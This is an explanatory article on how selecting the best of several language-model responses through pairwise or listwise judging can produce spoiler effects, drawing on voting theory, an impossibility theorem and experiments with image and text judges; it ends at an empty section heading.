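# Spoiler effects when the best of several model responses is picked by pairwise comparison

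## Picking one response out of several, and what a spoiler is

A language model usually gives different answers to the same prompt because it draws each word at random from a range of likely ones. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several responses, a judge assesses them, and the system keeps one. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model. In many systems, the judge compares responses two at a time, and a selection rule uses the results to pick a winner. This creates a problem that voting theorists know from elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning can still change who wins.

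Such a candidate is a spoiler. Among model responses, a spoiler is a newly added response that loses head-to-head to the current winner but causes that winner to lose overall. Suppose the result of each comparison stays fixed as responses are added, and the current winner beats every other response head-to-head. Voting theorists call such a response the Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner is then safe from spoilers, because a new response that loses to the Condorcet winner leaves it still beating every other response. If any of these conditions fails, a spoiler is possible. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* that no rule can prevent spoilers in every case while also treating voters and candidates equally and naming a single winner whenever all margins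 of victory differ.

### From one prompt to one response

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a typical procedure in which a model generates n solutions to a question, judges compare them in pairs, and the system returns the winner. The paper's experiments used n = 8 and a knockout, in which the winner of each match advances and the loser drops out. Each match removes one response, so a knockout among eight takes seven matches. Comparing every response with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, or 28 for eight responses.

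The extra matches give more information about how the responses compare, which some uses need. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a judge that takes exactly two responses at a time and uses it in both schemes. A knockout finds the best response to a question. For training, the judge compares every response with every other, and the wins and losses become Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

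The winning response may go to a user, or it may affect what a model learns. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* that when a judge compares computer-generated images, anything besides quality that sways its choice affects both the selected image and the training reward. Which other responses are in the comparison is largely luck. If a model happens to write a poor eighth response, and its presence moves the win from A to B, the user gets B for a reason that has little to do with the merits of A or B.

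### Three ways of judging

A judge can score each response by itself (pointwise), say which of two is better (pairwise), or look at all the responses together and name the best (listwise).

Pointwise judging protects against spoilers because the reward model scores each response without seeing the others. The highest score wins, so adding a lower-scoring response changes nothing. But the scores are often too coarse to separate good responses from slightly better ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values, so two thirds of comparisons between similar responses were ties. If a judge gives the same score to four responses whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the system picks one at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, when the best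 response would have given 0.90.

Landesberg then had the same model compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (About 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately bad one, which inflates both recovery figures.) The judge could evidently tell apart many of the responses that the scoring scale had left tied. Guan and Du explain this by analogy with an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is clearer instead of asking for their prescription. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can each look plausible alone, but the step where they differ stands out when a judge reads them side by side.

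Evidence is mixed on whether pairwise comparison picks better responses than pointwise grading, which scores each response alone. In the experiments of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and then judged them, and pairwise ranking beat pointwise grading. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its own pointwise grader, which had more context, did better than both a knockout and an all-pairs tournament, at lower cost. Landesberg also found that, under a strict token budget, comparing every pair of four responses did worse than pointwise scoring. Pairwise judging probably helps most where scores are coarse, and a good enough pointwise grader may make it unnecessary.

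Ten responses make 45 pairs, as *RewardAnything* (2025) points out, while a listwise judge can compare them all in a single call. But its verdict on A and B may depend on which other responses are in the list. A pairwise judge is given only two responses, so a system can store its verdict and reuse it when the other responses change.

Pairwise judges tend to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. In one of Chang and colleagues' training set-ups, the image that came first won 62.5% of comparisons. The usual fix is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order. Guan and Du keep a preference only if the two answers agree, and otherwise toss a coin.

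### Comparison tables, margins and cycles

The stored results of all head-to-head comparisons in a field make up its comparison table. Each entry is a margin, a measure of how strongly one response beats another. The simplest margin is votes for minus votes against. Suppose a judge compares three responses, A, B and C, ten times per pair, five times in each order. A beats B by 6 votes to 4, A beats C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 7 to 3:

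| Margin of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +2 | +2 |
| B | −2 | – | +4 |
| C | −2 | −4 | – |

A beats both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner. Both wins are narrow, and B beats C by a larger margin, but margins don't affect which response is the Condorcet winner.

When the judge is a model that reports probabilities, two calls can yield a finer margin. Chang and colleagues take the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other, and add them up over both orders. Write q for the judge's leaning towards x over y, and b for the bonus that any response gets from coming first. The judge's log-odds for x are q + b when x comes first and q − b when it comes second, and

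m(x, y) = (q + b) + (q − b) = 2q.

The bonus cancels, provided it is the same in both calls. If m(x, y) is positive, x beats y.

If one result in the table changes so that C beats A by 6 votes to 4, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a cycle, and there is no Condorcet winner because every response loses to another. A cycle can happen without anyone making a mistake. Holliday and colleagues use the classic case of three voters who rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

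### What can happen when a response joins

Go back to the table in which A is the Condorcet winner, and let a fourth response, D, join the field.

D may beat A and take its place because D is better. That is the whole point of sampling more responses.

D may also beat A because the judge is wrong. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models learn to favour superficial features, such as length or formatting, that happened to accompany good responses in their training data. D could win this way by being long-winded. Mistaken and deserved wins look the same in the comparison table, so finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer or a human rating, and fixing it requires a better judge.

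A spoiler effect is different, because D loses to A but still stops A from being picked. Suppose the selection rule adds up each response's margins and picks the highest total. Before D arrives, A has a total of 4, B has 2 and C has −6, so A wins. D then loses to A by 4 votes to 6 and to B by 0 to 10. This raises A's total to 6 and B's to 12, so the rule now picks B. Yet A still beats every other response, including D, and the judge's verdict on A against B has not changed.

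B's large win over D is information about B and perhaps deserves some weight. But D is only one random sample of what the model might have written. If the model had instead written a weak response that lost 0 to 10 to A and 4 to 6 to B, A would have stayed in front. Calling D a spoiler means only that the choice between A and B depended on a response that had already lost to A, and B might still be the better response.

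The condition that D must lose to A excludes cases where a newcomer changes the winner and should. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) give an example in *Split Cycle*. Suppose A beats C by a single vote. D then enters, beats A by a larger margin, and loses to C by a still larger one. All three now have a loss, C's is the smallest, and Holliday and Pacuit think C should win. They don't count D as a spoiler for A, because D's victory over A is a legitimate reason not to pick A.

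Their definition is narrower in that a spoiler must itself fail to win, whereas the definition above also covers a newcomer that loses to A head-to-head but is still chosen overall. Their broader requirement, stability for winners, rules out both cases. It requires that A still win if A would win without the newcomer and more voters prefer A to the newcomer than the reverse. Binary expansion consistency, the requirement in the impossibility theorem, is almost the same condition.

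### Florida in 2000

Voting theorists often illustrate spoilers with the 2000 American presidential election, which came down to Florida. In the official count, published in the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2000*, the Republican George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, the Democrat Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader of the Green Party 97,488. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

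Florida used plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. To show what such ballots leave out, Holliday and Pacuit imagine that voters had ranked Bush, Gore and Nader, with every Bush or Nader voter putting Gore second and every Gore voter putting Nader second. Gore then beats Bush head-to-head by 3,009,741 votes to 2,912,790 and beats Nader by a landslide, which makes him the Condorcet winner. Nader loses to Gore head-to-head, but Gore loses the election because Nader is on the ballot.

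Real Nader voters were less uniform. Herron and Lewis (2007), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid?*, studied about three million Florida ballots, using people's votes in other contests to place them politically. They concluded that at least 40% of Nader's voters in the state would have chosen Bush over Gore if they had turned out in a race without Nader. They call the usual story "rather misleading", but accept that the other 60% did spoil the election for Gore because the result was so close. A 60 to 40 split among Nader's 97,488 Florida voters would have given Gore a net gain of about 19,500 votes, and he lost the state by 537. Gore would still have won if only one in twenty of them had voted and they had split the same way.

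Florida's ballots did not show how Gore would have done against Bush alone, but a system that compares responses in pairs collects such head-to-head results. If one response beats all the others, a rule can use these results to pick it, and to keep picking it no matter how many responses that lose to it are added.

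## What voting theory requires and what it proves impossible

Choosing a winner is harder when there is no Condorcet winner, because any candidate a rule picks has lost to another candidate. To specify how a rule should behave in these cases, voting theorists borrowed two conditions from the economics of individual choice.

### Two conditions on choice

Picture a person choosing from a menu, and write F(S) for what the person picks from the menu S. F(S) may hold several options if the person finds them equally good. In 1971 the economist Amartya Sen identified two conditions on such choices:

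- Contraction consistency, or α: anyone who picks an option from a menu still picks it after other options drop off the menu. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, then S ∩ F(T) ⊆ F(S).
- Expansion consistency, or γ: anyone who picks an option from each of two menus also picks it from the two menus combined. In symbols, F(S) ∩ F(T) ⊆ F(S ∪ T).

Sen proved that, with finitely many options, a person's choices meet both conditions exactly when a single preference relation explains them, meaning that the person always picks whatever is at least as good as every other available option. If the person always picks exactly one option, α alone is enough, and the preferences form a ranking.

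A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks α. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is added. Sen used this case to argue that breaking α need not be irrational.

Chang and colleagues require AI judges to satisfy α. If a judge picks A from A, B and C, adding a fourth image may make it pick the new image, but must not make it switch from A to B. This is a fair standard for a judge that looks at all the images and chooses one, like a person choosing from a menu. It is too strict for a rule that combines many separate pairwise verdicts, because such a rule is more like an election.

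The earlier cycle, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, shows why. Each candidate comes first once, second once and last once, so a rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must declare a three-way tie. B is therefore among the winners, and by α it must remain so when C withdraws. But two of the three voters prefer A to B, so majority rule picks A alone. Requiring a single winner doesn't help, because whichever candidate the rule picks from the cycle loses to another by two votes to one, and α would require the rule to pick the same candidate from that pair. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, place difficulties of this kind in a long line of impossibility results, of which Kenneth Arrow's is the most famous.

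### Binary expansion consistency

Expansion consistency causes no such clash. Some rules treat voters and candidates equally, follow the majority when there are only two candidates, and still meet γ in full. To rule out spoilers, though, a weaker condition will do, in which one of the two menus is just a pair. This is binary expansion consistency, or binary γ:

If x ∈ F(S) and F({x, y}) = {x}, then x ∈ F(S ∪ {y}).

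If a rule picks x from the field without y, and picks only x when choosing between x and y, then it must still pick x after y joins the field. Adding y doesn't change any existing head-to-head results. In 1983, the economist Georges Bordes briefly mentioned a slightly stronger version, which requires the rule to keep picking x even if y ties with it.

The condition refers to what the rule would choose from the pair. Stability for winners, the requirement in Holliday and Pacuit's work on spoilers, refers to what the majority prefers. The two requirements are equivalent for any rule that follows the majority with two candidates.

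Such a rule must also include the Condorcet winner among its picks. When the Condorcet winner is the only candidate, the rule must pick it. If the rivals are then added one at a time, binary expansion consistency keeps the Condorcet winner among the picks at each step, because each rival loses to it.

Binary expansion consistency is limited because it only keeps a winner among the picks, without preventing other responses from being picked too. A rule that declares every response a winner, whatever the results, therefore satisfies it.

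### Rules that meet it and rules that do not

Binary expansion consistency requires that a winner still win after a newcomer that it beats joins the contest. Many well-known rules break this requirement. The table follows the classification by Holliday and colleagues.

| Rule | What it picks | Meets binary expansion consistency | Always picks a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split Cycle | Whoever is undefeated after the narrowest win in each cycle is struck out | Yes | Yes |
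| Banks | Whoever heads a chain, in which each member beats all later ones, that has no room for anyone else | Yes | Yes |
| Top Cycle | The smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered Set | Whoever is not covered, meaning that no rival beats both them and everyone they beat | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax | Whoever has the smallest worst loss | No | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs | Whoever comes top after wins are locked in from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | No | Yes |
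| Beat Path | Whoever has at least as strong a chain of wins to each rival as the rival has back | No | Yes |
| Borda | Whoever has the highest total of margins | No | No |
| Plurality | Whoever has the most first places | No | No |
| Instant Runoff | Whoever is left after repeatedly dropping the candidate with the fewest first places | No | No |

Voters usually know Borda as a points system that gives more points for higher places, but adding up pairwise margins gives the same winner. In the earlier example, adding D changed the Borda winner from A to B.

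Instant Runoff can produce spoilers, although its supporters often recommend it as a cure for them. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Out of 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive third. Another 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican, and the other 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. If only the Democrat and the Progressive run, the Democrat wins by 66 votes to 34. If the Republican also runs, the Democrat has the fewest first places, so Instant Runoff eliminates the Democrat, and the Progressive then beats the Republican by 63 to 37. The Republican's entry therefore changes the winner from the Democrat to the Progressive, even though the Democrat would also beat the Republican head-to-head by 63 to 37.

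Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path never fail like this, because they always pick the Condorcet winner, who here is the Democrat. They break binary expansion consistency only in fields where every candidate loses to at least one other. In those fields, unlike the first four rules, they pick a single winner in nearly every case. Holliday and colleagues proved that breaking binary expansion consistency and nearly always picking a single winner are connected.

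### The impossibility theorem

Their Theorem 2.11 concerns elections with up to four candidates. It shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if two candidates swap places on every ballot, they swap places in the result.
- Quasi-resoluteness: the rule picks exactly one winner whenever no two head-to-head matches have the same margin.
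- Binary expansion consistency.

The third condition, quasi-resoluteness, is deliberately mild. A rule that treats all voters and all candidates equally can't always produce one winner, because two voters with opposite preferences between two candidates give it no basis for choosing either. Quasi-resoluteness therefore requires a single winner only when the margins break every such symmetry, as they almost always do in a large election.

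The conditions cannot all be met once there are four candidates. With three candidates, four voting methods meet them all (Split Cycle, Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path). These methods pick the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the smallest loss.

To see what goes wrong with a fourth, suppose a judge compares each pair of four responses twelve times, with these margins:

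| Margin of row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +12 | −4 | +2 |
| B | −12 | – | +6 | −10 |
| C | +4 | −6 | – | −8 |
| D | −2 | +10 | +8 | – |

Suppose also that the rule handles a three-way cycle as those four rules do. With only A, B and C, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A's loss is the smallest, so the rule picks A. When D joins, it loses to A by 5 votes to 7, so A must stay a winner.

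But the responses in the same table could have been added in another order, starting with A, C and D. A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. D has the smallest loss, so the rule picks D. When B joins, it loses to D by 1 vote to 11, so D must stay a winner.

A and D both have to win, but all six margins differ, so only one of them is allowed to. Split Cycle picks both and so fails to produce a single winner. Minimax and Beat Path pick D, so adding D makes A lose even though A beats D. Ranked Pairs picks A, but here B is the spoiler, because the rule would have picked D without B, and D beats B by a large margin.

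### How the proof works

A rule doesn't have to favour the smallest loss, so the full proof must cover every other way of handling a cycle. Holliday and colleagues give a proof by hand for a variant with two extra assumptions: that the result doesn't change when every voter is copied the same number of times, and that it doesn't change when one copy of every possible ranking is removed, since those ballots cancel out.

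The proof starts from a cycle of three candidates with a large, a medium and a small margin. The rule must pick the candidate in one of the three positions. For each position, there is a four-candidate election containing two overlapping cycles of this kind, with a different candidate in the favoured position of each. As with A and D, each of these two candidates beats the one left out of its own cycle, so the rule must pick both, which is a contradiction. Two of these elections have 96 voters and the third has 768. This proves the result for rules that follow the majority in a two-candidate election. For a rule that follows the minority, reversing every ballot gives the same contradiction.

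Without the two extra assumptions there are too many cases to check by hand, so they used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of logical constraints. They first considered rules that depend only on the margins, and allowed only the margins 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Four candidates play six matches. There are 720 ways to assign six different margins to these matches and 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 46,080 tables. Under neutrality, tables that differ only in the candidates' names count as one, which leaves 1,920. Adding the tables for two and three candidates brings the total to 2,086.

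For each table and each candidate in it, a true-or-false variable records whether the rule picks that candidate. The solver found that no assignment of the 8,172 variables satisfies all 38,092 constraints. A subset of 716 tables was enough for a contradiction, but that is far too many for a readable proof.

Translating the voting problem into logic could have introduced a mistake. A proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, therefore shows that any rule meeting the conditions would give an assignment satisfying the formula. Lean had no SAT solver of its own at the time, so several standard solvers were used outside it to check that no such assignment exists. The result would be wrong only if all of them made the same mistake.

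That leaves rules that use whole ballots. Suppose one of them met all four conditions. For any table of margins, one could write a standard set of ballots that produces those margins, scaled up by a constant, and apply the rule to them. The result would be a rule that uses only margins and still meets the conditions, and the solver has shown that no such rule exists. For this to work, the standard ballots must come out the same whether one removes or renames a candidate before writing them or after. Older constructions lacked this property, so the proof uses a new one with 288 voters.

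The companion result, Theorem 2.8, allows ties but replaces quasi-resoluteness with two requirements that limit them. A two-candidate election must have a single winner unless it is a draw, and adding a candidate who loses to one of the existing winners must not increase the number of winners. The theorem shows that no rule can meet both requirements and the other three conditions in all elections with up to six candidates, but some rule can in all elections with up to five. Split Cycle violates the second requirement in the table above, where adding D increases the number of winners from one to two.

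### From voters to a judge

A judge that compares responses in pairs never ranks them, and its verdicts may not fit any ranking, so it is unclear whether a theorem about voters applies to it.

Suppose the judge compares each pair k times and must always name a winner. If x gets w votes against y, its margin is

w − (k − w) = 2w − k.

The margins in the table are all even if k is even and all odd if k is odd. Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that any such table is the margin table of some set of rankings.

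If the margins are all even, they can be built by adding voters in pairs. To give x a margin of 2 over y, one voter ranks x first, y second and the rest in some order, and the other ranks the rest in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, and they cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this gives each pair the right margin. If the margins are all odd, the construction starts with a single voter, whose ranking makes every margin odd, and pairs of voters then correct the differences in the same way.

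In the earlier table, A beats B by 2, A beats C by 2 and B beats C by 4. Eight voters produce the same margins if three rank the responses ABC, two BCA, and one each CAB, ACB and BAC. The judge made ten comparisons per pair, but a rule that uses only margins gives the same result for those comparisons as for the eight ballots.

The solver's result makes even this detour unnecessary, because it applies directly to tables of margins, without voters. A judge that makes twelve comparisons per pair can produce every table in the proof, so no rule that uses only its margins can meet the conditions. Eleven comparisons are also enough, because the proof needs six different margins but does no arithmetic with them, so they can be 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

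With ten or fewer comparisons per pair, the six matches among four responses can't all have different margins. Quasi-resoluteness then doesn't constrain the choice among them, and Split Cycle meets all the conditions. This helps little in practice, because a developer still has to return one response. Eight comparisons per pair are enough to give A and D the same competing claims as before, for example when A and D each beat B by 8, B and D each beat C by 6, C beats A by 4, and A beats D by 2.

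Some judges may also call a tie, so one table can contain both odd and even margins, which no set of strict rankings can produce. But Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, allows voters to rank candidates as tied. With such rankings, Debord's theorem implies that some set of voters can produce any table of whole-number margins.

Summed log-odds are not whole numbers, and two of them are almost never equal. The single-winner condition therefore applies to nearly every table of them, and the solver's argument works for any six different values. Many rules don't use the values. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) report in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* that Split Cycle, Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path need only the order of the margins by size, and that every possible order comes from some set of rankings.

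The theorem does not apply when a rule uses something besides the margins, such as a separate score for each response. It also assumes that adding a third response does not change the margin between the other two.

### Which conditions a developer needs

Political elections have good reasons for all four conditions. A developer choosing among responses can ask which of them are worth keeping.

Dropping anonymity doesn't avoid the impossibility when a rule picks a response from a table of margins. In an election, a rule can escape the theorem by giving one voter's ranking a special role. A developer who trusts one judge model more than another might count its votes twice. This changes the margins, but the rule still takes a table of margins as input, and the solver's result for such tables doesn't assume anonymity.

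The requirement of a single winner is harder to give up. A system that shows users several responses, or passes a shortlist to a person, can allow ties and use Split Cycle unchanged. A system that returns one response must break the tie, and if it uses only the margins and treats responses equally, the theorem applies again. The theorem covers only rules without chance, so it doesn't exclude a coin toss, but in the table above a coin toss would still cut A's chance of winning from certainty to one half when D is added. Naming one winner has other drawbacks too. Holliday (2026) proved in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria* that no quasi-resolute rule can meet three other reasonable conditions together: always pick a Condorcet winner, never pick a candidate that loses to every other, and never drop a winner because one more voter ranks it first.

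A developer could instead settle for a weaker requirement than binary expansion consistency, such as ruling out only newcomers that make a winner lose without winning themselves. Holliday's simple method for four candidates meets this weaker requirement. It picks the candidate with the most wins or, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest loss. In the table above it picks D, so D still takes the win from A despite losing to A.

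Another option, which Holliday and Pacuit (2021) built into a rule in *Stable Voting*, is to let a winner lose its place only to a candidate with the same kind of claim. A would win without D and beats D by 2. D would win without B and beats B by 10. Stable Voting picks D because its claim rests on the larger margin. This gives a defensible reason for A's defeat, though A still loses to D, a newcomer it beats. The rule takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. *Stable Voting* defines it by removing candidates and applying the rule again to the rest, and *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) shows that the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But eight responses have only 255 non-empty subsets, so this hardly matters for an ordinary best-of-n system.

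Neutrality is the condition that a developer has the least reason to require. Candidates for office and their supporters can complain if the rule favours someone else by name, but responses can't. If all the responses come from the same model and prompt, the order in which the model produced them is unrelated to their quality, so favouring earlier ones in a deadlock does no harm on average. A rule that settles cycles by a fixed order of the responses can meet every other condition in the theorem.

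Neutrality is still useful in practice. If a rule depends on the order, shuffling the same eight responses can change the output, which makes results harder to reproduce and faults harder to find. Chang and colleagues count independence from order as a strength of their rule, Swap-Pair. It removes covered responses, ranks the rest by wins and breaks ties by summed margins. Shuffling changes its pick only if responses tie on both wins and margins, which happened in none of the 384 groups they stored. But Swap-Pair can't protect every winner when a response is added. In the four-response table, it picks A before D is added and D afterwards.

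A developer who gives up neutrality can avoid most of the problems with shuffling by tying the order to the responses themselves. A pointwise reward model could score each response separately, and the rule could use those scores to settle cycles. The scores don't change when a new response is added, so the order among the existing responses stays fixed. Coarse scores would leave some responses tied, and breaking those ties would need a second criterion, such as a random number that each response receives once and keeps. The rule would no longer treat responses equally, but the unequal treatment would be based mostly on a judgement of quality, which is what the developer wanted from the comparison.

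## Does the judge's verdict on a pair depend on the other responses?

Binary expansion consistency is a requirement on the selection rule and takes the judge's verdicts as given. Adding a response adds a row and a column to the comparison table but leaves the existing margins unchanged. If A was selected before and beats the new response, but B is now selected instead, the rule caused the change, because the judge's verdict on A and B is the same as before.

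Elections mostly fit the assumption that the verdict on a pair doesn't depend on the other options, since a voter who ranks A above B need not reverse that order when D enters the race. A listwise judge, which sees all the responses at once, might reverse it. If that reversal produced a new winner, the change would not be evidence against the rule used to pick the winner.

Judging each pair in a separate call avoids the problem, as Chang and colleagues note, because D can't influence a judge that reads only A and B.

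The only exception found is tiny and comes from batching. Servers often process many calls at once, which changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. In batched runs, 99.72% of pairs had the same winner as in separate runs, and the final pick matched in 99.5% of 1,200 sets of three images.

### Adding worse images to a list

Chang and colleagues tested what happens when a judge does see everything at once. They took 300 prompts from a public collection in which people had ranked nine generated images per prompt. For each prompt, they showed a judge the three highest-ranked images and a fourth image in one message and asked which was best. They repeated this with up to fifty different fourth images per prompt and recorded whether the winner ever changed.

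The fourth image had to be worse than two of the contenders, A and B, in the same judge's view. It had to score at least one point below both when the judge rated it alone, and lose to each of them in two-image comparisons, in both orders. At most six of the fifty could come from the same prompt as A and B. The rest were images that people had ranked last for other prompts.

A judge that rates two contenders almost equally might switch between them by chance at least once in fifty attempts. To control for this, the researchers added fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image, with slight changes in compression, brightness and position. The table gives the share of prompts on which the winner changed at least once, for five open-weight judges. The last column gives the same difference when the judge was shown only two images at a time and Swap-Pair picked the winner.

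| Judge | Fifty worse images | Fifty copies of one | Difference (points) | Difference when judging in pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 | 0.4 |

The added image almost never won. With Qwen3-VL-32B it won in 0.1% of trials, so nearly all the changes were switches from one contender to another. For one prompt, 34 of the 50 worse images moved Qwen3-VL-8B's choice from A to C, while none of the 50 copies did. The effect also appeared on 100 held-out prompts, where the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B was 20 points.

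The screening questions covered faithfulness to the prompt and visual flaws, whereas the final question covered the match to the prompt and overall quality. This mismatch hardly matters, because when the two Qwen judges compared the images in pairs on the final question, the added image lost to all three contenders in 99.6% of cases.

The differences of 22 to 31 points come from a search through fifty images. They show that there is often a bad image that can change the winner, but not how often any given bad image does so. When a single worse image joined the three contenders, the winner among them changed for 19 to 27% of prompts, depending on the judge. Adding a slightly altered copy changed it for 19 to 26%, and adding a grey square for 15 to 22%. Listwise judges thus react to almost any addition, and part of the reaction may come from the longer list. Because the copies also affect the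 judge, subtracting their effect probably understates the total influence of the added images.

The effect is strongest in close contests. The difference for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8 when the contest was less close, between the images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth. Best-of-n sampling produces many close contests, because all the responses come from the same model.

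One experiment closely resembles best-of-n sampling. Chang and colleagues kept seven images that one generator had made for a prompt and changed only the eighth. Every eighth image they tried came from the same generator and prompt, and lost to each of the other seven in pairwise comparison. Even so, switching between these images changed Qwen3-VL-8B's pick among the other seven more often than switching between copies of one such image. The difference was 17.6 percentage points in the share of groups where the pick changed.

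### Attempts to repair the list

The usual remedy for an unreliable listwise judge is to show it the same list in several orders and average its answers. With four orders, the difference for Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 31.1 to 26.3 points, and for Qwen3-VL-32B it rose from 22.4 to 24.7. Averaging reduces the advantage an image gets from its place in the list, but the worse image is in every order, so it can still affect the judge's answers.

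Label debiasing, which estimates and corrects for a judge's preference for an answer such as "3" regardless of which image has that number, left differences of 30.8 and 24.4 points. The researchers also blocked attention between the images so that the model processed each one separately. The difference grew to 110% of its original size for the smaller Qwen model and 191% for the larger one, probably because the model still had to use all the images together when it chose a number. The judges also agreed less often with people about the best image.

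Another method judges each image in turn while replacing the others with noise. It nearly eliminated switches between contenders, but the worse image then won about a quarter of the time.

Removing poor images before the judge sees the list worked better. The researchers had the judge score each image alone, dropped those that scored well below the second best, and listed the rest. This cut the difference to 3.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 5.4 for Qwen3-VL-32B. But screening helps only when a score can identify the poor image. For 58 prompts, the researchers found images that scored within a point of a leading contender but lost to both A and B in pairs. For these prompts, screening left the difference unchanged at 8.6 points.

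### Text responses

Chang and colleagues ran a similar search with written answers. They had Qwen3-VL-8B choose among three answers to a question about an image, and varied one that the judge considered worse. Across 486 questions, the winner changed for 45.9% when they used different worse answers and for 9.7% when they used near-identical copies. This 36.2-point difference is larger than any in the image experiment, but it comes from a single judge.

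They could not run the search on Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model that returns text without probabilities, so they gave it the images that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B, three for each of 120 prompts. Opus changed its answer for 15.8% of prompts with these images, compared with 12.5% for randomly chosen worse images and 20.0% for copies. When they repeated the identical question for 60 of the prompts, the answer changed for 18.3%. The images selected using Qwen had no detectable effect on Opus. But Opus's answers varied so much on repetition that the test could have missed a moderate effect, and images selected to affect another judge are a weak test.

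In an earlier test with purely written responses, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) had two Llama 3 models rank responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. It compared the ranking of A, B and C with that of A, B and D, keeping A and B in the same order in the prompt. Replacing C with D reversed the judge's preference between A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When C or D came first in the list, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

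This is the same failure in a more ordinary setting, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Tripathi and colleagues don't report the number of comparisons or how often the preference reverses when the same list goes to the judge twice. They also didn't require C and D to be worse than A and B, so some reversals may have been reasonable.

### A pre-registered test of a decision model

Jev is a hosted model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Small changes in the probabilities are easier to measure than changes in a written answer. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev with 299,463 calls, and they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the main run. Jev sorted banking queries, requests to an assistant and news stories into categories.

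For each text, they measured the log-odds between the correct category and its strongest wrong rival, with and without a third option. They ran every set of options more than once to subtract the variation between identical calls. They measured the shifts on the 647 of the 2,500 texts where both categories had a real chance.

Every kind of added option shifted the log-odds. In the banking and assistant tasks, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17 in the same comparisons. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability caused a shift of 0.20 to 0.23. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 0.70 into roughly 0.63 or 0.76, which is often too little to change the winner. Across all the banking queries, an ordinary added option changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6%, compared with about 1% between identical calls. Effects were larger in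 longer lists, with a typical shift of about 1 for 255 options.

An option similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which helped the correct one. The effect was stronger when the option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The paraphrase took most of its probability from the original wording, and the correct category's average probability fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640.

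Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes/no question about each option. Adding options then had almost no effect on the scores, but choosing the option with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Ties explain little of this loss, since options tied for the highest score in only 3.9% of calls. The loss of accuracy is a reason to try separate pairwise comparisons before giving up comparison altogether.

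The study covers one version of one model and tasks with short category names, so its numbers may not carry over to judges of long responses. The effect also appears in Laya, an open decision model. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) found that each doubling of the number of options raised Laya's log-odds of the correct option over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07, on synthetic texts labelled by another language model. In Jev, by contrast, long lists of unrelated options eventually favoured the wrong answer, so a correction fitted to one model may shift another's verdicts in the wrong direction.

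### Similar responses on the same menu

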